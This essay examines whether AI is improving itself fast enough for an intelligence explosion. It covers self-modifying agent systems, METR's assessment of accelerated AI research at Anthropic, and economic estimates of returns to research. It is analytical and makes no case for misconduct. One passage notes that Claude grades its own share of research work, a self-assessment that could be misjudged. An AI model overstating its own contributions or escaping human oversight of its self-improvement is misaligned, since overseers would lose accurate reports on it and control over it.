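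This is a real case of AI improving the process that makes it, but the gain was small. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1 per cent. If software efficiency doubles every six months, as Forethought estimated, one such saving equals less than three days of ordinary progress. AlphaEvolve may have helped more by reducing work on kernels from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. People still have to decide what to ask for, which can be slow. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions.

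Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve works in a similar way but needs far fewer attempts. One test problem was to fit 26 circles into a square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) reports that the system beat AlphaEvolve's solution after trying only 150 programs, where such systems typically need thousands. It needed fewer partly because a novelty filter rejects a new program before running it if the code is too similar to code already in the archive. When the search always started from the best program, it improved quickly and then stalled. It kept improving when it chose which programs to modify by both their score and their number of offspring, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does.

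ShinkaEvolve also worked on a problem from AI research. Some language models contain many small networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each piece of text. Training needs a penalty to keep the model from using some experts too little. ShinkaEvolve searched for a better penalty for only 30 rounds, because each test meant training a small model with 64 experts, eight of them active at a time. It added a term to the standard penalty to increase the use of experts that the model hardly uses, and the new version did consistently better in a model about five times as large. Lange and colleagues had to write the objective by hand, and they leave systems that set their own objectives to future work.

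### Eight days without supervision

The AI company Weco built AIDE², a system that improves an agent for doing AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent gets a fixed budget to improve the code for various tasks, such as training a model. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code and keeps the new version if it does better on data that the research agent never sees.

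AIDE² ran unattended for eight days and tried 99 rewrites, accepting seven. The research agent's average grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for Weco's own research agent, which people had developed over two years. Two further runs accepted only two and four rewrites. The final agent also matched or beat Weco's on four benchmarks not used for selection, so the gains did not come only from learning the test. One of the four was in weather forecasting, a subject absent from the selection tasks.

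The outer loop always rewrote the best agent so far, unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine. Hill-climbing was therefore enough for seven improvements in a row. But the loop found a more varied way to search. The first research agent always worked on its best solution, while the final one alternates between five strategies, such as cautious changes and aggressive rewrites. Every five steps, it continues its best solution under a different strategy. It also gives the model short summaries instead of the whole history, which made prompts about fifty times shorter on some benchmarks. On a fixed budget, shorter prompts can allow more attempts.

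The final agent includes a rule meant to stop it from choosing a solution that scored well by luck, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on their test runs, they found it had never changed a choice. They say they don't know which parts of the agent account for its performance.

The systems differ in how much they are able to change:

| System | What it may change | What people fix |
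|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's prompts, tools and working methods | The model's weights, the benchmark, the rule for choosing parents |
| AlphaEvolve | Code for a given problem, including code used to train Gemini | The problem, the starting program, the evaluator |
| ShinkaEvolve | Code for a given problem, including agents and a training penalty | The objective, the tests, any code marked as off limits |
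| AIDE² | The research agent's prompts, memory and search method | The models' weights, the tasks, the budgets, the grading, the agent that does the rewriting |

None of these systems directly changes the weights of the model it runs on or chooses that model's training data. AlphaEvolve comes closest, since its faster code was used in training Gemini.

### Better at making the next improvement

Self-improvement accelerates only if agents get better at improving agents, which doesn't necessarily follow from getting better at their tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine offers some evidence that this can happen. Its search reached 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench when improved agents made the changes, compared with 39.0 per cent when the first agent made them all. More of the new agents could also still edit code, 51.3 per cent compared with 32.5 per cent. But the benchmark and the self-modification both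 consist of editing code, so skill at one helps with the other.

Even within coding, an agent's high score doesn't reliably predict how well its descendants will perform. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), therefore guides its search by the performance of an agent's whole line of descendants.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) tested whether skill at making improvements extends beyond coding. The original Darwin Gödel Machine follows a procedure written by people to decide what to improve, whereas a hyperagent can rewrite that procedure. The researchers first evolved hyperagents on two tasks, predicting which papers a conference would accept and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. They then moved the hyperagents to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the part that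 makes the changes and gave it 50 attempts to produce a better grader.

The evolved hyperagents raised grading accuracy from 0 to 0.63. In the typical run, neither the original hyperagents nor agents that a customised Darwin Gödel Machine had evolved on the same two jobs achieved any gain. When the researchers transferred only the part of the evolved hyperagents that makes changes, the gain was still 0.62, so nearly all of the gain came from skill at improving. During evolution, the hyperagents had added a memory for lessons from earlier attempts and code that records which changes helped.

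This is the clearest evidence so far that a system can become better at improving, but the figure of 0.63 overstates the effect. The starting grader scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from fixing that. In a longer, 200-round test in which the hyperagents could keep changing themselves, the evolved ones had a head start but finished at 0.64, compared with 0.61 for fresh ones, a difference that could be chance. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

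Weco's eight-day run can't show whether an improved agent is better at improving agents, because Weco's own agent did all the rewriting. To test this, Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an ignition test. They had the research agent from the 47th step do the rewriting and compared it with Weco's agent. Each made three runs of 50 steps from the same starting point. The average final grades were 0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for Weco's. The evolved agent came close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with 40 for Weco's, but the runs varied too much for the researchers to call either agent better. If an improved agent is only as good at improving agents as the one that made it, the loop can continue, but nothing in it would make it speed up.

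Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese review of the field, concludes that systems can now improve themselves within fixed limits, but that there isn't enough public evidence that the improved versions are better at improving. The hyperagents are a partial exception, because the evolved ones were clearly better at improving than the ones they came from, at least when starting a new task. No experiment has shown such a gain repeating over several generations, which an explosion would need.

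A fixed model may also limit all these loops, because better prompts, tools and memory can improve its performance only so far. Clune's programme would also have AI search for new architectures and learning algorithms, and testing each idea means training a network. Zhang and colleagues envisaged agents that rewrite their own training scripts, but left this to future work because training a large model takes so much computation. The companies that train the largest models can afford that kind of search, though for now their staff still take part in it.

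## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

The experiments on self-improving agents were small, and nearly all of them left the underlying model unchanged. AI now takes part in much more of the development process at the companies that train the largest models. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI models can do, studied the effect at one of these companies. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI.

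### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in as much time as two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, headcount, AI use and the computing power used for training (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026), but METR neither requested nor received access to those models.

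Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks (those that a program or a language model can grade) about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR added that a speedup of 1.3 times or 3 times would not have surprised it.

METR had sole control of its conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of possible bottlenecks. It said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers, which is believable because a faster research method would be valuable to a competitor. But the removals mean that outsiders can check only part of the case for the doubling.

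### An index of ability

The part they can check is mostly an index, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI designed the original to combine many benchmarks into one scale, because old benchmarks become too easy for new models and new ones are too hard for old models. Each model gets a number for its ability, C. Each benchmark gets a number for its difficulty, D, and another, α, for how sharply scores on it rise with ability. The expected score is

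score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A program assigns each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, choosing the numbers that best reproduce all the known results. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. The index can compare two models tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models have been tested on both benchmarks.

This is a single scale of the kind Togelius distrusts, and its formula determines what counts as an equal step. On a given benchmark, going from 95 to 99 per cent raises a model's measured ability more than going from 50 to 80 per cent does. When models answer almost every question on a benchmark correctly, a few questions can change this measure a lot, and METR notes that models are getting closer to that point on Anthropic's benchmarks.

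| What METR compared | Pace since October 2025, relative to earlier |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, including redacted evidence | About 2 times |

The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate moves further when METR changes its assumptions, for example about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. At 1.1 times, there would be hardly any acceleration to explain. METR offers two possible explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep,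 or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The rise could also be partly a single jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that, judging by public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's model Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump with Mythos also fits quite well if progress afterwards is 1.63 times as fast as before, which would still be an acceleration, though a smaller one.

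### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take METR's figures to mean that AI makes progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. That figure follows if AI accounts for 80 per cent of a doubling in speed, since 2^0.8 is about 1.7.

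METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said the biggest was probably hiring. Another researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they try far more ideas. Anthropic's staff disagree about how much of the speed-up comes from AI. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that growth in research compute brings AI's share below half.

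Even at 80 per cent, AI is not yet improving itself without human help. An Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), quotes METR's understanding that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it could do so soon.

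METR also found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power or data, holding back Anthropic's progress. Anthropic redacted the details, so we can't tell how easily one could appear. A bottleneck may become visible only after everything around it has sped up, as happened with human review of code at Anthropic. The finding is good evidence that progress could continue at its current pace for a while, but weaker evidence that it could go much faster.

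### What the companies count

Anthropic also estimates that Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It publishes the estimate so that outsiders can follow how far AI is building its own next version, according to *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company collected about 15,000 model development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much they used AI. A separate Claude model then graded the tasks on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4,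 AI does most of a task from high-level instructions and people only supervise. By August, AI was at least collaborating on more than 90 per cent of the work, but none of it had reached AL5.

Claude does both the investigating and the grading, so if it misjudges its own contribution, the error could affect every category. The jump from 1 to 26 per cent may also exaggerate how much changed, because a task counts only once AI goes from collaborating to leading, and many tasks may have been just short of that in February. Nor does the share of work that AI leads measure how much faster research is going, since the tasks it doesn't lead may still determine how long a new model takes.

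In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the goal of building an automated AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company itself decides when it has reached milestones like these, and they describe what a system can do rather than how much it speeds up research. An automated intern can save its supervisors months of work, or take up so much of their time that they gain very little.

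Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per engineer measures quantity, and Anthropic calls it "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, calculated what the rise would mean for research if the new code were as good and as concise as the old. In every economic model he used, coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher gets done (Kwa, 2026). For example, if coding and everything else count equally, and only coding increases, eight times as much code multiplies research output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. If AI writes twice as many lines for the same job, useful code rises only fourfold, and research output doubles. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

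Researchers' own estimates are much higher. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and had reason to. In a METR (2026) survey of how much value AI added to people's work, METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that people misjudge how much AI helps them. METR (2026) also reviewed a staff survey in an Anthropic risk report from February, objected to its small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

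### Checkable work and judgement

METR measured its doubling on well-specified tasks, but AI research also involves work that nobody can grade quickly. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check the answers. It found no acceleration on a fourth, the WeirdML V2 benchmark, but had too little earlier data to be sure. Companies have focused their training on programming and mathematics, so the acceleration may not extend to other work.

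METR tried to test this in its next capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. The update extends METR's plot of "time horizons". METR times people on a large set of tasks and uses those times to measure difficulty. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people. In the original plot, from March 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months, and for more recent models it has doubled about every four. A horizon of one day doesn't mean that a model works for a day, or that it can do everything a person does in a day. The shorter doubling time means that progress on this scale has sped up, but if the horizon kept doubling every four months, the pace would be steady from now on.

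METR's time horizon update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. In one test, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers found none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tests and was not surprised by the results.

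Designing a useful evaluation requires deciding what is worth finding out, so this test comes close to measuring the ability that Stanley considers essential to discovery. These are only two tests, and METR ran them on public models, while Anthropic's researchers have stronger ones. Still, the results suggest that AI currently helps people carry out research faster more than it helps them choose what to research. If that continues, people will be able to try many more ideas but will still have to pick the good ones.

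### Superintelligence within a year

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks a doubled pace is a bigger change than it sounds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves:

1. A model's ability depends on training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods. Training compute isn't growing any faster than before, so better methods have to supply all of the extra progress. If each used to supply half, methods now have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra puts the figure at 2.5 to 3, and widens it to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
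2. Finding better methods takes both research labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase by a factor of 4 to 9.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner. After several months of this, the necessary increase may be about tenfold.

Cotra compares the tenfold figure to each researcher having ten days for every day that passes outside. This differs from giving each researcher nine more colleagues, who would get in one another's way. She notes that her figure is surprisingly close to the 12 in the Slack polls, but says it could easily be much higher or lower. The agreement is weak support, since both numbers are so rough.

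If the acceleration compounds, what she calls a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lifland and colleagues, AI forecasters at the AI Futures Project, also changed their minds after METR's assessment. The most bullish of them had given a 50 per cent chance that AI would be able to replace a company's human researchers before 2029. Now all of them think this will probably happen in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. Others changed their forecasts less. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

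Cotra's third step is also a reason to doubt the extrapolation. If improvements keep getting harder to find, AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at its doubled pace, so it could be far more helpful to researchers next year without progress being any faster. As in the growth model, the pace rises only if AI's help grows faster than the difficulty, and we can't tell whether it does from a single estimate of the current pace.

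Few forecasters expected even a doubling by now. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), AI experts gave a median probability of 20 per cent to a threefold acceleration by 2029. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record at predicting events, gave it 8 per cent. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If METR is right, Anthropic is already halfway from its old pace to three times that pace, with more than two years left. That makes 8 per cent look too low, though a doubling at one company doesn't prove any of the forecasts for 2029 wrong.

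Sceptics can point out that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and that investors might pay a lot for a company whose product helps build its own successor. Anthropic supplied the data and could refuse individual requests, and METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises the redactions. One member of METR's team also received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company. This person declined the offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

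But Anthropic's earlier public statements had made the acceleration look smaller. In August its public risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, which also read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold by mid-July. A company preparing to list its shares may want to look fast to investors but safe to everyone else, so it has reasons both to overstate and to understate the acceleration. The hidden evidence is a more serious problem than the share sale, because METR relied on it to judge that AI caused most of the acceleration.

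### A doubled pace and a rising pace

A year of twice the usual progress can come about in several ways, and only some of them involve the rising pace that an intelligence explosion requires. Suppose an index used to go up by 15 points a year, or 3.75 a quarter, and then goes up by 30 points in a single year. Here are three ways that could happen:

| Points gained in | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Whole year | Next year, if the pattern continues |
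|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One jump, otherwise the old pace | 3.75 | 18.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 30 | 15 |
| A steady doubled pace | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 30 | 30 |
| A rising pace | 4.5 | 6.5 | 8.5 | 10.5 | 30 | 62 |

All three are "twice as fast" over the year. By the last quarter, research with the rising pace is going 2.8 times as fast as it used to, while in the first row it is back to its normal speed. The numbers are invented, but the scale is realistic, since dprkay puts the recent trend in Anthropic's index at 29 points a year.

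It would be hard to tell the steady pace from the rising one using measurements taken during the year. The two differ by at most 4 points at the end of any quarter. That is only a little over twice the gap dprkay found between pairs of models that appear to be versions of the same one, and the index is based on few models. Six months into the next year, the rising pace would be 12 points ahead. The scores of the next few internal models should therefore make it much clearer whether the pace is steady or rising, provided that Anthropic dates each model by when its staff could start using it. Release dates would be misleading, because a model can help build its successor before the public sees it.

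The scale would still be a problem, since an index's formula alone might make the pace appear to rise. A better measure is the computing power needed to train a model of a fixed ability. If that amount halves in six months, then in five, then in four, software is improving at a rising pace whatever formula the index uses. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress, but Anthropic redacted them.

To find out whether AI is the cause, outsiders would also need to know how headcount and research compute changed over the same months. A company could test whether AI's help is growing by giving researchers similar projects and randomly assigning each researcher either the newest model or last year's. If those with the newest model finished much sooner, that would be better evidence than a poll. Projects that start with choosing the question would be the most informative, because models were weakest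 at that kind of judgement in METR's tests.

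## Whether improvements get harder to find faster than AI research labour grows

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the fish near the surface are caught first and each one after that takes longer to catch. Economists have measured improvements getting harder to find in this way in several industries. This seems to make an intelligence explosion less likely, but in a self-improvement loop each improvement would also increase the AI research labour available to find more.

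### Chips, crops and drugs

The best-known measurements are in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones (whose growth equation the models of AI borrow) and two colleagues. They define research productivity as an output's rate of growth divided by the amount of research that went into it. Computer chips make a good test because the number of transistors on a chip grew steadily, doubling about every two years, a pattern called Moore's law. If research productivity had stayed constant, the same amount of research each year could have sustained that pace. But Thorstad reports that productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up with Moore's law only by doing far more research.

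Thorstad cites similar findings in agriculture and medicine. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries' spending on agricultural research rose by more than 60 per cent after inflation, while growth in crop yields slowed by 15 per cent. Each dollar therefore bought a little over half as much growth as before. In medicine, a billion dollars of research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and to less than one in the 2000s.

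He argues that the difficulty lies in the problems rather than in the people working on them, so AI researchers would run into it too. He makes an exception for the part of the difficulty that comes from having to master an ever larger body of knowledge, which is easier for a machine.

But falling productivity doesn't show that a self-improving technology would slow down. The chip industry had to hire its extra researchers, whereas more efficient AI software supplies extra research labour by itself. Whether AI progress slows then depends on the returns ratio, r, the number of doublings of efficiency gained per doubling of research effort. A similar ratio for chips was about 5. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors doubled 21.5 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort grew eighteen-fold, or 4.2 doublings. If every doubling of the transistor count had also doubled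 the amount of chip research, Moore's law would have sped up enormously, even though ideas were getting harder to find.

That ratio applies to transistor counts and doesn't carry over to AI. But it does mean that an estimate for AI has to compare two growth rates, not just show that one is unfavourable.

### An estimate from two growth rates

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, make such an estimate for AI. It has three steps:

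1. The computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls to about a third each year. Efficiency therefore triples, which is 1.58 doublings a year.
2. Research effort combines staff, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI researchers, each weighted by its share of spending. Staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the supply of AI chips 3.3-fold. Cunningham and colleagues take total effort to have tripled each year, which is also 1.58 doublings.
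3. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an r of 1.

An r of 1 is exactly on the border between growth that speeds up and growth that slows down, but this is a coincidence of two rough figures. If effort really grew at half the assumed rate, or 1.7-fold a year, r would be 2. If it grew at twice the assumed rate, or ninefold a year, r would be 0.5. With no duplicated effort, each doubling of efficiency would take 29 per cent less time than the last if r were 2, and twice as long as the last if r were 0.5.

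The growth in efficiency is uncertain too. The table applies the same three rates of effort to the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | r if effort grows 1.7-fold | r if it grows threefold | r if it grows ninefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pre-training, small models) | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2.5-fold (pre-training, largest models) | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
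| 3-fold (pre-training) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 3.5-fold (all of training) | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 10-fold (all of training) | 4.2 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The gap between the first two rows is a reason to be cautious about predicting an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware. If new methods help large models more than small ones, some past gains depended on companies building ever larger models, and the same methods might have achieved less with a fixed amount of computing power.

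The growth in effort may also have changed recently. Nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on running AI researchers, so the calculation treats this spending as small. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, r could be lower than 1. It is too early to calculate the new r, because the method assumes steady growth and the discoveries from this extra effort may not have been made yet.

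Forethought made a simpler comparison, between the rate of software progress in several areas of computer science and the growth in the number of people working on it. It found that progress was probably faster, which suggests an r above 1. But the computing power available for experiments also grew over those years, so a comparison that counts only people credits them with progress that came from added computing power. Forethought's range for fixed hardware, roughly 0.5 to 2, happens to match the range that a twofold error in effort produces in the middle row of the table.

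Other economists have found that ideas in AI get harder to find. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho surveyed ways of estimating this in 2024, and Cunningham and colleagues cite their work as evidence that software progress would not accelerate if research effort stayed fixed. According to the economics blogger Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found in November 2026 that AI progress had sped up but that each unit of it cost more than the last. An explosion is less likely if ideas get harder to find, but these results don't show that r is below 1, just as the eighteen-fold fall doesn't show it for chips.

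### Thorstad's five reasons

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may come close to the human level. He objects to the claim that its growth would then keep accelerating until AI was orders of magnitude beyond us. The growing difficulty of finding ideas is one of his five reasons. The others are:

- A single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, as Amdahl's law implies.
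- Hardware runs into physical limits. The best chips already use transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- Intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power brought only steady, linear gains.
- An extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. Rapid growth often stops, and in 1960 a famous model of world population, fitted to its accelerating growth, predicted an infinite number of people by 2026.

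Thorstad thinks Chalmers's evidence falls well short of this standard. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by arguing that a fairly small difference in ability allowed Alan Turing to design a computer, when an average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but couldn't have designed a computer, so the example is about skill at design rather than intelligence.

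The best reply to Thorstad, suggested by the chip figures, is that progress can speed up while ideas get harder to find, as long as r is above 1. The acceleration doesn't have to last forever. The philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, compares it to exponential growth, which often turns out to be the beginning of an S-shaped curve.

Linear gains on some scale of AI ability could still be enough for research to accelerate, if each step multiplied research effort by the same factor or more. Chess ratings work in a similar way. A 400-point advantage means odds of about ten to one, whatever the players' level, so a player whose rating rises steadily has exponentially growing odds against a fixed opponent.

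These replies considerably weaken the fishing argument, but Thorstad still has a strong objection to overconfidence. He complains that the Turing example concerns only one point on a curve, and the same is true of every estimate of r. A few years of data can make a period of acceleration plausible, but they can't show whether r would stay above 1 while software improved a millionfold.

### How strong the loop is today

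We can predict acceleration from the returns ratio alone only if AI does all the research, so that doubling its efficiency doubles research effort. While people still do part of the work, each doubling increases research effort by less. To see whether the present loop could sustain itself, we also need to know how much improvements in AI have increased research effort so far.

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate the strength of the loop using the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is equivalent to 3.55 doublings of efficiency. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, which is two doublings.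 If r is 1, the strength of the loop is 2 divided by 3.55, or 0.56, and it would have to be 1 for progress to keep its pace with no growth in staff or computing power. Better AI has added about 9 per cent to research effort for each point on the index, and self-sustaining acceleration needs more than 15 per cent.

In September, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) published a much lower estimate in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*. He thinks the loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself", which puts its present strength between 0.1 and 0.2. He expects AI to improve extremely fast compared with almost any other technology, but he doesn't expect an intelligence explosion anytime soon. In his chart, he cites a model from the Elasticity Institute for the loop's strength. Cunningham and colleagues all belong to that institute.

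Much of Naam's evidence comes from OpenAI. He reports that its models needed human help with much shorter research tasks than coding benchmarks had suggested. OpenAI also used 124 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) per researcher, which is nearly seven doublings, but each researcher ran only 1.6 times as many experiments, about two thirds of a doubling.

The gap between his estimate and the other one depends largely on what we count as research effort. The table uses three measures of it, each with r at 1 and the same 16 points of progress. METR (2026) notes that the sources of the two self-reported figures both urge great caution in interpreting them.

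| Increase in research effort | Strength of the loop | Pace of progress compared with no help from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times, reported by Anthropic's staff | 0.56 | 2.3 times |
| 2 times, reported by technical workers in METR's survey | 0.28 | 1.4 times |
| 1.6 times, from experiments per researcher at OpenAI | 0.19 | 1.2 times |

The last column comes from adding up the gains from each round of the loop. Suppose larger training runs and more staff improve a model by one point. At a strength of one half, the better model helps researchers find methods worth another half point, which lead to another quarter point, and so on, for a total approaching two points. A loop with half the strength needed for runaway growth can therefore still double the pace of progress.

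Counting experiments gives a result within Naam's range, but it may understate how much AI helps research. A company with a fixed amount of computing power can't run many more experiments, but its AI might make each one more useful by catching bugs or ruling out bad ideas beforehand. Self-reports tend to overstate the gain, because people overestimate how much AI helps them. Even if a fourfold gain for staff were accurate, total research effort would grow by less, since research also depends on computing power. Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence for this part of their calculation.

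Naam's argument is weaker where it moves from today's loop to a fully automated one. He is right that diminishing returns would remain even if AI did all the research and coding. But his figure, that the loop is five to ten times too weak, comes from a period when people still did much of the work. As AI takes over the rest, the loop's strength should rise towards r, minus any loss from a shortage of computing power. If r is anywhere near 1, a fully automated loop wouldn't be five or ten times too weak.

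In his next essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), Naam gives a better reason to think automated research might disappoint. He reviewed experiments in which many agents worked in parallel and found that they often solved problems faster, but that their ability to solve harder problems soon stopped improving much. Estimates of r come from years when companies mostly added people, whose training and interests differ. If a million copies of one model duplicate more of each other's work than a million people would, r for AI research is lower than the historical figures. The evidence is mixed, however. In his introduction to the essay, Smith notes that many people attribute OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in the mathematics of fluids, to a large swarm of agents.

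### What METR's finding changes

Naam also argued that AI progress showed no sign yet of accelerating. Less than six weeks later, METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, mostly because of AI. If AI makes progress there about 1.7 times as fast as it would be otherwise, the loop has a strength of 0.41, which makes it about two and a half times too weak, rather than five to ten times.

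But a sudden increase in help from AI can make a weak loop look strong for a while, because progress speeds up immediately and the growing difficulty of further improvements slows it only later. METR's finding is therefore good evidence against Naam's claim that nothing had accelerated, and moderate evidence that he underestimated the loop's strength. It doesn't contradict his conclusion that the loop can't yet sustain itself.

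That conclusion is less secure than it looks, because the figures are averages over 16 points of progress. Cunningham and colleagues think that each point now adds more to research than it used to. If the first eight points added nothing and the last eight produced the whole fourfold gain, the strength of the loop has recently been 1.1, which is enough. The loop is also strong enough if the gain was even but r is 2 instead of 1. In a METR (2026) research note, two of these researchers call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

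### Ceilings

The limits that must eventually bring r down are already close for some parts of the process. A kernel that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Training as a whole has had far more room to improve, since reaching GPT-2's level took about 700 times less computing power in 2026 than in 2019. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts than others, which could cause growth spurts that end when the remaining parts use most of the resources. If two parts use equal resources and AI reduces one part's use to zero, overall efficiency doubles and then stops rising.

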